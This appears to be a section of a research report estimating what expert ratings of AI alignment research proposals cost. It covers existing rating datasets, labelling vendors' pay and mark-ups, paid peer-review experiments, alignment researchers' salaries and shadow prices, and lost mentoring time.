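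### Ratings that experts have already made

TASTE and LMCA seem to be the only sizeable collections of this kind that include safety research, and the groups behind them share the data on request. Baig and colleagues describe TASTE as the first benchmark for evaluating AI safety research and say LMCA is the closest to it in subject.

The closest collection outside safety is from a study by Si and colleagues, in which researchers reviewed ideas about language models. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) analyses 228 of those ratings, covering 98 ideas. It repeatedly splits each idea's ratings into two halves and finds an average correlation of only 0.26 between the halves for novelty. Most ideas had two ratings, so this is roughly the correlation between two reviewers' scores. The NeurIPS figures that Arbuzov and colleagues used imply a similar correlation of 0.29, so low agreement about research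 isn't unique to alignment.

Reusing old reviews avoids most of the cost. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to ICLR and labelled them with the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the papers. That is eight times as many proposals as TASTE has, but the reviewers had read finished papers, so their scores may reflect the quality of the results as well as the plan. *TastyBench* uses no raters and relies on how quickly a paper gains citations, which its creators suspect is a flawed measure of research taste.

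Alignment organisations also rate proposals as part of their normal work. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in the first selection round for the Fellows Program without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Recording the rankings and reasons from such rounds would add very little to the selectors' hours. A developer could use these records to start training a reward model, but would need new ratings once training had changed what the proposal-writing model produces.

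## What are expert raters paid?

A developer that can't spare its own researchers for rating can pay an expert-labelling vendor for raters' time. Vendors recruit through public job listings that usually state an hourly rate, so raters' pay is fairly easy to find. The developer pays the vendor more than this rate, but vendors rarely publish their prices.

### What vendors offer people with doctorates

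Mercor's rates depend heavily on the field. Its job advertisement *PhD Student / Graduate* offers people with doctorates in subjects such as philosophy and linguistics $40 to $45 an hour to write and correct answers used to train a model. Another, *STEM PhDs and Technical Domain Experts*, offers scientists and engineers $55 to $80 an hour to write difficult problems, although its text gives a top rate of $90.

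Published machine-learning researchers can earn more. In July 2026, Mercor's *ML Research PhD Experts (ICML / NeurIPS / ICLR Publications)* offered $60 to $100 to people with a doctorate and at least one paper at a main conference. According to Mercor's *Research Experts for Frontier AI/ML Open Questions*, comparable machine-learning projects have paid $70 to $120.

The job closest to rating alignment research, in Mercor's undated listing *AI Research Scientist*, pays $105 an hour. Contractors judge whether machine-learning papers are sound and original, and check the reported results against the code and logs. Mercor's *[Contract] STEM PhD (AI Subject Matter Experts)* seems to describe the same study and is open to doctoral students. OpenTrain AI's *ML Research Paper Reproduction Evaluator* (2026) advertises similar work, ranking AI systems' attempts to reproduce published papers. It requires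 a doctorate and two papers at top conferences, but doesn't give a rate.

There seems to be no public job listing for judging alignment research itself. Mercor's *AI Evaluation* listing offers "safety specialists" $47 to $90, but they assess how AI systems behave, and some have non-technical backgrounds.

Mercor's overall average is a poor guide to what a researcher would earn, because many of its contractors are bankers, lawyers or software engineers. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reports the company's claim that it pays $86 an hour on average, with listings from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor has also advertised up to $200 for emergency physicians.

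Other vendors pay people with doctorates similar amounts:

- Scale AI offers $80 to $100 to doctorate holders, postdocs and professors. An older advertisement, Human Frontier Collective's *Machine Learning Fellow*, offered up to $80, and the current version sets pay project by project.
- Surge recruits through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation. In August 2026 it advertised $25 to $50 for generalists and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*.
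- Handshake, a student recruiting site that moved into AI training in 2025, gives its range as $30 to $125.

One Handshake project paid well above that range. *Handshake Opportunity* (2026), a notice from USC's Viterbi engineering school, advertised $160 to $185 an hour for postdocs and professors to check how accurately a model had read their own published papers. The high rate may reflect seniority, but probably also scarcity, because only a paper's authors can do that job. Judges of a small speciality such as control are nearly as hard to replace, so a developer looking for them should expect to pay closer to $185 than to $105.

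Rates for machine-learning researchers in general don't seem to be rising. Mercor's *CS and Machine Learning PhDs*, posted about a year ago, offered the same $70 to $120 that Mercor quotes now. Mercor's gross revenue rose from $760 million a year at the end of 2025 to $3 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to *Mercor*, a profile by the investor-data company Sacra. Vendors have apparently found enough people with machine-learning doctorates without paying more. That is mildly encouraging for the loose pool of raters, but it is weak evidence about the much smaller number of people with alignment experience.

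### What the buyer pays

Sacra's profile puts contractors' share of Mercor's gross revenue at 60% to 70%. The rest covers Mercor's costs and profit. The price to the buyer is then:

buyer's price per hour = rater's pay per hour ÷ share of revenue paid to raters

An average wage of $86 implies a price of $123 if the share is 70%, and $143 if it is 60%.

There doesn't seem to be a firmer published figure for the share, but Mercor's January 2026 claim that it pays contractors about $2 million a day allows a rough check of Sacra's range. That is $520 million over 260 working days, or 68% of the $760 million in annual revenue that Sacra estimates for the end of 2025. Over 365 days it would be $730 million, or 96% of revenue, which is hard to reconcile with reports that Mercor was profitable. The claim therefore supports Sacra's range only if "a day" means a working day.

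The table applies the same share to the other rates. Handshake may keep a different share than Mercor does, so the bottom row is an especially rough estimate.

| Raters | Pay per hour | Estimated price to the buyer per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social science doctorates, Mercor | $40–45 | $57–75 |
| STEM doctorates, Mercor | $55–80 | $79–133 |
| Published machine-learning researchers, Mercor | $60–100 | $86–167 |
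| Evaluators of machine-learning papers, Mercor | $105 | $150–175 |
| Postdocs and professors checking readings of their own papers, Handshake | $160–185 | $229–308 |

Contrary Research reports that Surge charges between 50% and ten times more than its competitors. But Surge prices its work by the project and sells some finished datasets, so converting its prices into an hourly rate requires knowing how many hours of expert work they cover.

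A developer could avoid the vendor's mark-up by hiring raters directly. Much of the vendor's fee pays for finding and vetting raters, and that service is worth less in a field where about 2,000 people meet the middle criterion and many are named on staff pages or papers. Paying evaluators $105 an hour directly would save $45 to $70 an hour. For the earlier hypothetical job of 6,000 rater-hours, the saving would be $270,000 to $420,000, easily enough to hire someone to handle the contracts and scheduling.

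Security is another reason to hire directly. Hackers who got into Mercor's systems claimed to have taken four terabytes of data, and Meta paused its work with the company while it investigated. A developer may not want an unreleased model's research plans on a vendor's platform.

### Screening, rejected work and quality checks

Candidates usually do some unpaid work before they earn anything. The older Mercor listing for machine-learning doctorates includes a test of 30 to 60 minutes, and Mercor pays for an hour of the candidate's time only if they pass and join the project. Candidates for Mercor's standing pool spend about 20 minutes on the application and an AI interview, then wait from a week to several months for an invitation that may not come. Handshake, by contrast, pays accepted candidates for about two hours of training modules, a quiz and a practice task.

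Unpaid tests can lower a rater's effective hourly pay. Suppose each test takes an hour, one in five leads to a 20-hour project at $100 an hour, and the vendor pays only for the test that succeeds. The rater works 25 hours for 21 hours' pay, which is $84 an hour. Busy researchers may also refuse to take a test, especially if an AI conducts it.

Quality checks raise the buyer's cost. Surge gives applicants an entry test modelled on the real work, then monitors them with hidden quizzes and manual reviews. Some vendors also hire experts to do the checking. Mercor offers $70 to $90 an hour for an *ML Challenge Task Auditor*, who assesses whether machine-learning tasks for training and testing a model are rigorous and writes feedback on them.

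If the buyer pays for both checking and rejected work, the cost of an accepted rater-hour is roughly

P × (1 + c) ÷ (1 − r)

where P is the price of an hour, c is the number of hours of checking per hour of rating, and r is the share of work that the buyer rejects. With a price of $150, twelve minutes of checking per hour and 10% rejected, an accepted hour costs $200. Those inputs are invented, because vendors don't seem to publish rejection rates. A vendor may also absorb these costs in its mark-up, in which case adding them again would count them twice.

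For alignment research, disagreement between experts probably costs more than careless work does. Baig and colleagues got one usable pair of proposals per rater-hour, mostly because they discarded preferences that were weak or too close. Each usable pair would cost about $150 to $175 at the estimated hourly rate for Mercor's paper evaluators. LMCA took 8 to 24 rater-minutes per critique, which would cost $20 to $70 at the same rate.

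Remote hiring also brings fraud. Sacra's profile cites reports of manipulated bonus payments at Mercor and suspected North Korean infiltration of its network of experts. A buyer who recruits from a small research community can check identities by asking colleagues.

### Payments for reviewing alignment research

Two projects have offered money specifically for judging alignment research, both paying per review. ILIAD (2025), which runs conferences on conceptual and mathematical alignment research, first tried unpaid reviewing. It gave each submitting author two random papers to review, so people often judged work outside their expertise, and it took more than eight months to publish nine papers. Besides the lack of pay, the organisers' inexperience and other priorities contributed to these problems.

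ILIAD offered reviewers for ODYSSEY, its 2025 conference, $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. It also offered $100 to the reviewer who wrote the "reviewer abstract", a short public assessment that helps readers decide whether to read the paper. The organisers put the total at about $850 per paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus the abstract. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to reply to authors after the conference. Either the payments or the conference deadline could explain why the first reports were prompt.

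The same community then planned the Alignment Journal, with payments of roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and about $3,000 per paper. Its proposed schedule was:

- $100 plus $20 a page, excluding appendices
- double that amount for an excellent review
- $100 for each week before the four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $100 + $400 + $100 = $600. An excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. Reviews of short papers would earn less than the advertised minimum. For example, a standard review of a ten-page paper, delivered on the deadline, would earn $300.

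The hourly value depends on how long the review takes:

| Payment | If it takes 4 hours | If it takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average ODYSSEY review, $300 | $75 an hour | $50 an hour |
| Standard journal review of 20 pages, $600 | $150 an hour | $100 an hour |
| Excellent journal review with abstract, $1,500 | $375 an hour | $250 an hour |

An ordinary first review usually takes four to six hours, so the bottom row is too optimistic. A reviewer who spent twelve hours checking proofs and writing the abstract would earn $125 an hour. The standard review pays more than Mercor's $105 an hour only if it takes less than about 5.7 hours, and the discussion with the authors could easily push it past that. The journal would therefore pay about what a vendor pays, without a vendor's mark-up.

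The Alignment Journal has since begun operating, with eight senior editors and philanthropic funding. When it announced them in 2026, it was inviting authors of selected papers to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The announcement doesn't mention reviewer pay, and there seems to be no public confirmation that the proposed pay schedule took effect.

The journal's rates may not apply to other alignment research. It focuses on theory and conceptual work, and rejects benchmark papers and most interpretability results that lack a formal claim. Reviewing theory and conceptual work may well take more than four hours, while reviewing an experiment plan of a page or two would take less than one.

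### Does pay bring in more reviews?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Cotton, Alam and colleagues offered reviewers for the journal *Critical Care Medicine* $250 in alternating two-week periods from September 2023 to March 2024 (*Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*).

| | No payment | $250 offered |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 301 | 414 |
| Accepted the invitation | 48% | 53% |
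| Completed the review | 42% | 50% |
| Median time to complete | 12 days | 11 days |
| Median quality, rated by editors out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

The rise in completed reviews is barely statistically significant, and the rise in acceptances could be due to chance. Completed reviews rose partly because people who accepted a paid invitation were more likely to deliver a review (94%) than those who accepted an unpaid one (88%).

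Each additional review cost about $1,600, because the journal also had to pay everyone who would have reviewed for free. For every 100 invitations, it would spend about $12,400 on 50 reviews, 7.6 more than it would have received without paying. The effect is so uncertain that the true cost per additional review could be far higher.

A medical journal can get the same increase for free by sending 18% more invitations, but a developer who wants ratings of control research would soon run out of qualified people to ask. A modest rise in the share of people who say yes is therefore worth much more when the pool is small.

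The experiment also tested a small payment of $250. If these reviews took four to six hours, that is $42 to $63 an hour, well below the $100 to $200 an hour that Mercor advertises for emergency physicians. Offering the market rate might have had a larger effect, but nobody seems to have tested that in an experiment.

Payment may speed up reviews more than it increases people's willingness to review. Cotton and colleagues cite an earlier trial at an economics journal in which a $100 gift card cut the median review time by eight days. Their own payment saved only one day, perhaps because reviewers at the medical journal were already quick. Saving even a few days would help a developer whose training run has to wait for fresh ratings.

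Other publishers have adopted payments without testing them against a control group. From April 2026, the Journal of Finance pays referees $250 for a report that the editor certifies as both timely and high in quality, according to its *JF Referee Honorarium & Credit Policy Updates*. Referees who don't choose how to receive the money within 60 days of accepting the invitation lose it. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations, mainly of social science, offers $200 to $400 on average for a complete evaluation delivered on time, according to its *Brief version of call*.

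The psychology publisher advances.in pays $100 per review. Its founder told Times Higher Education (*Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?*, 2026) that attracting reviewers had been easier than persuading authors to submit to an unknown journal. More than 500 reviewers have registered for a journal that has published 50 papers. But registering takes much less effort than reviewing, so this is weak evidence about how many would review.

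Experts also do a lot of unpaid reviewing. The Unjournal's *Why pay evaluators (reviewers)?* quotes a survey in which economists spent an average of 12 working days a year refereeing, usually unpaid. That is about 5% of a working year, the same share assumed for raters in the earlier example. But refereeing helps the reviewer's own field and counts as a professional duty, while rating plans for an AI company may feel more like a favour to the company.

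### Who can't take the money

Some qualified people aren't allowed to accept payment. The Alignment Journal expects that rules will bar most people at government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US National Laboratories, from taking its fees, along with foreign graduate students on education visas. Paying their travel costs instead generally doesn't help, because US tax and visa rules treat that as compensation.

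Some vendors exclude people based on their visa or work authorisation. Mercor's listings rule out holders of an H-1B visa, which ties a foreign worker in the United States to a sponsoring employer. They also rule out people on STEM OPT, a permit that lets foreign graduates of American science degrees work for a limited time after their studies. Scale AI's *Machine Learning Fellow* requires full-time authorisation to work in the United States. Handshake's *Introduction to the MOVE Program* makes participants responsible for complying with their own visas. These rules most affect early-career researchers, who have the most reason to want the money. They are one reason to assume that only 20% to 50% of qualified people are available.

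The Alignment Journal plans to let reviewers direct their fee to a charity, though it admits this is a much weaker incentive than keeping the fee. A developer could offer the same choice, or arrange for a government institute's staff to provide ratings as part of their normal work.

Employers also impose limits. A company that builds AI systems has an obvious reason to stop its researchers from training a competitor's model. Even when employers allow outside work, confidentiality can make the ratings less useful. Mercor's terms prohibit raters from using their employers' confidential information in its projects, so a rater couldn't explain a low score by citing unpublished experiments at work that showed the proposal would fail.

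Others will object to the client or the terms. Handshake doesn't publicly name the AI companies it works with, which is a problem for a safety researcher who would help only some of them. Mercor names the client to candidates when it invites them to a specific project. Handshake and its clients own whatever the rater produces, and a rater who cites their own papers in a prompt also licenses those papers for use in training.

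### Who won't find it worthwhile

For senior people, the fee may be too small. Someone on $500,000 a year earns about $250 per working hour, so $600 for a review that takes four to six hours would be 40% to 60% less than their usual hourly pay. For someone on $40,000, the same fee would be 5 to 7.5 times their usual hourly pay. Tax and paperwork make small fees worth even less. A reader of the *Times Higher Education* article pointed out that many British employees never have to file a tax return, and that review fees would mean they had to start dealing with the tax authorities.

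Pay should therefore attract junior researchers more than senior ones. That suits a developer who uses the middle criterion, which doesn't require seniority. A developer who insists on senior raters may have to offer something besides money. The Alignment Journal lets reviewers sign their public assessments, and Scale AI offers its experts the chance to co-author research. Members of its network co-wrote *SciPredict*, the study in which experts forecast the results of experiments.

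## What is an hour of a senior AI researcher worth?

An AI company pays no extra wages when it asks its own researchers to rate proposals, because their salaries stay the same. But rating leaves them less time for research. The shadow price of their time is the value of one more hour of this scarce resource, whether or not anyone pays that amount for it.

### A laboratory with 40 senior hours

Suppose a laboratory has 40 hours of senior time a week to divide between research and rating. It does the most useful work first, so each further block of ten hours adds less. These values are invented:

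| Block of ten hours | Value per hour in research | Value per hour in rating |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1,000 | $700 |
| Second | $800 | $500 |
| Third | $600 | $300 |
| Fourth | $400 | $100 |

The best plan is 30 hours of research and 10 of rating, which together produce $31,000 of value. A 41st hour would go to rating, where the second block is worth $500 an hour. If V(H) is the most value the laboratory can get from H hours, then

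shadow price = V(41) − V(40) = $31,500 − $31,000 = $500

The shadow price calculation doesn't use the laboratory's wages. Suppose the laboratory pays senior staff $300 an hour. If it could hire equally good people at that rate, it would add 20 hours a week and stop, because the next hour would be worth only $300. The shadow price stays above the wage only when something prevents hiring, such as a shortage of qualified people. Such a shortage is plausible in alignment, where only about 250 people meet the strict criterion.

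Nobody can fill in a table like this for real alignment research, because the findings have no market price. Pay is the obvious substitute, since an employer normally won't pay more for someone's time than it expects to gain from that time.

### Posted salaries

OpenAI and Anthropic advertise salaries of about $300,000 to $500,000 for alignment researchers. OpenAI's job listing *Researcher, Alignment* offers $295,000 to $500,000, and another OpenAI role, researching the safety of AI agents, pays at least $380,000. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* offers $350,000 to $500,000. The maximum in an earlier Anthropic listing for the same role was $340,000, so the top of the range has risen by almost half.

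Google DeepMind posts lower figures. Its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) offers $174,000 to $253,000 plus a target bonus of 15%, but requires only three years' experience. Its *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026) is a better comparison for senior people, at $262,000 to $365,000 plus a target bonus of 25%. All three companies also grant shares, but their listings don't give the value.

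Pay varies more among non-profits than between the best-paying non-profit and the companies. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, offers researchers $250,000 to $450,000 and is willing to go much higher for exceptional people. Its *Member of Technical Staff* listing offers $286,000 to $503,000. In 2024, METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. FAR.AI, another non-profit, offers $100,000 to $175,000 in its *Research Scientist* listing for someone senior enough to lead a research agenda.

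Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute probably pay closer to FAR.AI's rates than to OpenAI's, if only because they have no shares to grant.

### Pay including shares

Shares add a great deal to salaries. Anthropic's average employee cost the company $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026), which draws on the company's share prospectus. That is about $1.28 million a year, more than two and a half times the highest posted salary for an alignment researcher there.

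OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. An alignment researcher with the average award and a salary in the posted range would have received $1.8 million to $2 million.

The company's British subsidiary spent even more per person. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI’s UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people, or about $3.1 million each. Salaries alone averaged £794,000, about twice the top of OpenAI's posted range for alignment. One-time bonuses may explain part of the difference. CTech reports that OpenAI gave its research and engineering staff bonuses in August 2025, some worth several million dollars, so 2025 may not be a normal year.

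A typical alignment researcher's pay is hard to infer from these averages. They include sales and administrative staff, and AI researchers get the highest pay, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report. That suggests the average researcher earns more than the average employee. But a few huge packages can raise an average a lot, so the median researcher could still earn less than these averages.

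### The exceptional offers of 2025

In 2025 Meta was reportedly offering top researchers up to $100 million to join. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a Chinese essay on AI pay, reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann both confirmed that Meta was making offers, but that a Meta spokesman denied anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

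Kabir mentions an even larger package at Meta, reportedly worth more than $1 billion, whose recipient left after a year. Packages this large usually pay out over several years, so someone who leaves early presumably gets only part of the money. Leaving is also common at Meta, which hired 778 research scientists in one year and lost 785, according to 宁.

### Hourly rates

At 1,800 working hours a year, $1 million is about $556 an hour. The table converts the main figures to hourly rates. Google DeepMind's figures include target bonuses, and the $100 million offer is assumed to be spread over four years.

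| Package | Type of figure | Per year | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI research scientist | Posted salary | $100,000–175,000 | $56–97 |
| Google DeepMind research engineer | Posted salary and bonus, without shares | $200,000–291,000 | $111–162 |
| METR researcher | Posted salary | $250,000–450,000 | $139–250 |
| Google DeepMind senior staff scientist | Posted salary and bonus, without shares | $328,000–456,000 | $182–253 |
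| OpenAI alignment researcher | Posted salary, without shares | $295,000–500,000 | $164–278 |
| Anthropic alignment researcher | Posted salary, without shares | $350,000–500,000 | $194–278 |
| Average Anthropic employee, third quarter of 2026 | Reported from the prospectus | $1.28 million | $713 |
| OpenAI alignment salary plus the average 2025 stock award | Estimate from posted and reported figures | $1.8–2.0 million | $1,000–1,110 |
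| Average employee of OpenAI's UK subsidiary, 2025 | Reported from company accounts | $3.1 million | $1,720 |
| Meta's $100 million offer | Reported and disputed | $25 million | $13,900 |

People at these companies may work much more than 1,800 hours a year. The Chinese summary gives average pay at OpenAI's UK subsidiary as about £1,000 an hour, which implies a working year of roughly 2,300 hours. If that is right, the company's hourly rates should be about a fifth lower.

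Even without the Meta offer, the highest figure in the table is about 30 times the lowest. An hour of alignment research is unlikely to be worth 30 times as much at one employer as at another, so at least some of these figures must be poor measures of its value.

### Reasons to think the time is worth more than the pay

Some safety researchers accept less pay than they could get elsewhere. For example, someone who earns $175,000 at FAR.AI but could have had $400,000 and shares from OpenAI gives up $225,000 a year, or $125 an hour, ignoring the shares. If they do this because they think their current work matters more, they must think an hour of it is worth at least the $222 that OpenAI would have paid.

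There are other reasons to take the lower salary, though. The FAR.AI job is remote, some people don't want to work for a company that builds powerful AI, and not everyone at a non-profit has an offer from OpenAI.

METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", so researchers who work there mostly give up stock. Someone who turned down an average OpenAI stock award to join METR gave up about $833 an hour, more than three times the top of METR's posted salary range. So a non-profit salary can be a very poor guide to what a researcher could earn elsewhere.

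Employers also expect to keep part of the value their staff produce, or they would have no reason to hire. Mann called Meta's reported offers cheap compared with the value the companies create. He meant commercial value, and no one seems to have measured what share of the value of a safety researcher's work the employer keeps.

I would give the most weight to the argument that published safety research helps people who didn't pay for it. If METR designs a better test and five AI companies adopt it, all five benefit, but METR's researchers don't earn five times as much, because pay only has to reflect what the employer gets.

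### Reasons to think it is worth less

Companies bid partly to keep people away from their rivals. 宁 argues that buyers base the highest pay on how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person. This can raise the shadow price of a researcher's time. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $2 million a year to their employer, and their move to a rival would cost the employer another $3 million in lost advantage. The employer would pay up to $5 million a year, or $2,778 an hour, to keep them.

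But when a researcher spends an hour rating, the employer loses only that hour of work, worth about $1,111 on average. It keeps the advantage it would lose if the researcher left for a rival. In this example, using pay as the shadow price would overstate the cost of rating by a factor of 2.5.

I think this is the best reason to leave the Meta offers out of the range. They may have been sensible bids, but much of the money was for where the person works rather than what they do in a given hour.

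Pay in shares is also hard to interpret because its value can change after the employer grants it. If an employee receives $400,000 of shares and the price rises fivefold, they end up with $2 million, but the employer never decided that their year's work was worth that much. The shares can also lose value, because shares in a private company are worth only what somebody will eventually pay for them. OpenAI's large stock awards depend on investors' expectations too. They equalled 46.2% of revenue, compared with about 6% on average at 18 technology companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. If investors became less optimistic, the same awards would be worth less, even if the researchers' work stayed the same.

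Much of what companies pay for also has little to do with alignment. One full experiment in training a large model can cost 100 million yuan (about $15 million) or more, according to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 华尔街见闻 article on the competition for AI staff in China. A researcher who prevents one failed run can therefore be worth several years of a very high salary.

Alignment researchers benefit from this competition because many of them could do product work instead. In its alignment job listing, OpenAI asks for strong engineering skills with large machine-learning systems, which its product teams also need. The salary has to be high enough to keep such people on the alignment team, even if the company values their alignment work at much less.

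The shadow price of a researcher's hour depends on whose goals we use. If a company moves a researcher from product work to rating, it loses work that may well be worth what it pays for the hour. Someone who cares only about alignment would count that as a small loss, or none. If the hour comes out of alignment research, both the company and that person lose something, but pay doesn't directly measure the loss for either.

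### Average pay and the next hour

Even if a researcher's annual pay matched the value of their year's work, dividing it by 1,800 hours would give only the average value of an hour, which can differ from the value of one more hour. In the invented laboratory, the 40 hours are worth $775 each on average, but one more is worth $500.

Real averages can be even more misleading. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives quarterly revenue of $17 billion and staff spending of $1.7 billion. The average monthly cost per employee implies about 5,300 employees, so revenue was roughly $7,100 per staff hour. This does not show that another hour from one researcher would bring in $7,100, because the revenue also depended on a huge amount of computing power. The company also made an operating loss.

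Employers pay researchers partly for things that hardly depend on hours worked. Chinese AI companies hire researchers partly for their knowledge of how a rival trains its models, and 华尔街见闻 reports that some candidates give away technical details in the job interview. An employer might get much of what it wanted from such a hire within weeks. After that, an hour the researcher spends on rating could cost the employer far less than the hourly pay suggests.

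The value of a researcher's time also depends on how soon the rating is due. A researcher who can rate at any time in the next month will probably drop something unimportant, but one who has to finish by Friday because a training run depends on the ratings may have to drop something that matters.

Larger requests also cost more per hour. In the invented laboratory, the first ten hours taken from research cost $600 each and the next ten $800 each. A developer who wants an hour a week from each senior researcher can therefore use a lower shadow price than one who wants two days a week.

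### A range for the shadow price

A range of $100 to $2,000 an hour seems defensible for senior alignment researchers. The ends rest on very different assumptions:

- $100 assumes that the top of FAR.AI's pay range ($97 an hour) is a fair measure of what an hour of alignment research is worth. Everything that AI companies pay above this would then come from rivalry, share prices and the value of product work.
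- $2,000 assumes that an OpenAI salary plus an average stock award (about $1,000 to $1,110 an hour) captures only half the value, with the rest going to the employer or to others who use the research. The factor of two is a guess.

The geometric mean, about $450 an hour, is a reasonable central figure because it is above the posted salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic and below Anthropic's average cost including shares. Someone who thinks good alignment research could prevent a catastrophe might value an hour at far more than $2,000, but they would need an argument about the research to justify that, because pay data can't support it.

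At $450 an hour, the 90 rater-hours behind TASTE would cost about $40,000. They would cost $9,000 at the low end of the range and $180,000 at the high end.

The range is too high for many of the people who could do the rating. About half of those who meet the middle criterion are authors outside the known safety organisations. Many of them are probably doctoral students, who earn far less than a senior researcher at FAR.AI. Vendors' paper evaluators cost a developer an estimated $150 to $175 an hour. At the central figure, a senior researcher's hour costs 2.6 to 3 times as much, so using senior raters makes sense only where their judgments are worth that much more to the developer.

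## What research goes undone when senior researchers rate?

A developer can pay senior researchers to rate, but the payment doesn't bring back the research they would otherwise have done. It therefore makes sense to count the cost in research as well as in money. Suppose 100 senior people, about 40% of the central estimate for the strict pool, each give part of a 40-hour week to rating and work 2,000 hours a year:

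| Share of time spent rating | Hours per person per week | Rater-hours per year | FTEs lost | Fellows the same hours could supervise, at two hours a week each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 10,000 | 5 | 100 |
| 10% | 4 | 20,000 | 10 | 200 |
| 25% | 10 | 50,000 | 25 | 500 |

MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026. Even the rating time in the 5% row would cover most of the mentoring that a cohort of that size needs.

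The FTE column can understate the loss, because hiring, email and planning meetings take just as much time when someone takes on rating. A team lead with only 20 hours a week left for research and supervision would lose half of that time by rating for ten hours a week.

### Experiments, supervision and review

Nobody seems to have recorded what alignment researchers drop when they start rating. They probably cut their own experiments first, because nobody else is waiting for the results. Supervision meetings are already scheduled, so supervision would shrink later, when researchers take on fewer fellows or students. They may also review fewer of their colleagues' drafts, since reviewing uses the same skill as rating and is easy to postpone.

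Losing an hour of supervision may set research back more than losing an hour of experiments, because it affects a whole week of someone else's work. MATS fellows work 40 hours a week and should expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Mentor time in the streams listed in MATS's *Autumn 2026* ranges from a default of 30–60 minutes a week to two or three hours for some fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

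Suppose an hour of the mentor's research is worth four hours of the fellow's. A one-hour meeting is the better use of the mentor's time if it saves the fellow more than four hours of wasted work. If it saves eight hours, the meeting is worth two hours of the mentor's research. The second and third hours with the same fellow probably help less than the first. But a mentor who can't spare one hour a week has to turn the fellow away, and the field may lose that fellow's whole week of research.

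Some evidence suggests that supervision time matters. In a MATS alumni survey, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, though 82% said the same about their peers. The mentors who provided less value were generally those with very little time. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022), a study of academic careers, found higher dropout among people trained in big groups by highly productive mentors, unless they collaborated often with the mentor. This is a correlation, and mentors may choose to work more with students who were already likely to stay.

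Other staff can do some of the supervising. In summer 2023, fellows who used the coaching service at MATS spent an average of 3.4 hours with it and reported gaining an average of 22 productive hours. The typical gain was probably smaller, because fellows valued the service at $3,705 on average but the median valuation was $750. Hiring more research managers could therefore free mentors to rate, although *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review, describes research managers as particularly hard to find.

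### What organisations told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people AI safety organisations need. The interviews pointed to a shortage of senior people who can supervise. Even an organisation with money to hire can't grow quickly, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops. Organisations therefore prefer people who need little supervision and reject promising candidates who would need more.

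Automation seems to be increasing the demand for senior judgment. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, which junior engineers often accept. The organisations expected that over the next two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people who can recognise promising research, the same people a developer wants as raters.

The interviews can't establish how much research the field loses when a supervisor loses an hour. MATS describes its write-up as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The questions were about hiring, not rating. A researcher who declines to rate also won't necessarily supervise anyone instead. MATS chose which organisations to interview, and some of the larger ones said internal headcount rules stopped them from growing even when they had the capacity.

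Other evidence suggests that the field is not short of supervision hours alone. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. MATS took only 27% of the people who offered to mentor in winter 2026. Some of those it turned down may have been poor mentors, but if supervision hours were the only shortage, the field would presumably have found a use for more of them. The review also concludes that senior researchers are scarce, but it relies heavily on the MATS interviews, so it adds little independent support.

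### Cheap research and expensive judgment

AI agents can now do some alignment research very cheaply. The agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Wen and colleagues scored each method by how much it recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. Nine agents recovered 97% of the gap in five days, working a total of 800 hours. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in seven days.

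That comparison favors the agents, because the humans tuned four existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The total costs may also have been similar. Two people working seven eight-hour days put in 112 hours, which would cost about $17,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers in their own study. So the agents mostly got a better result for the money.

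The result also generalized only partly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, but a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system produced no statistically significant improvement.

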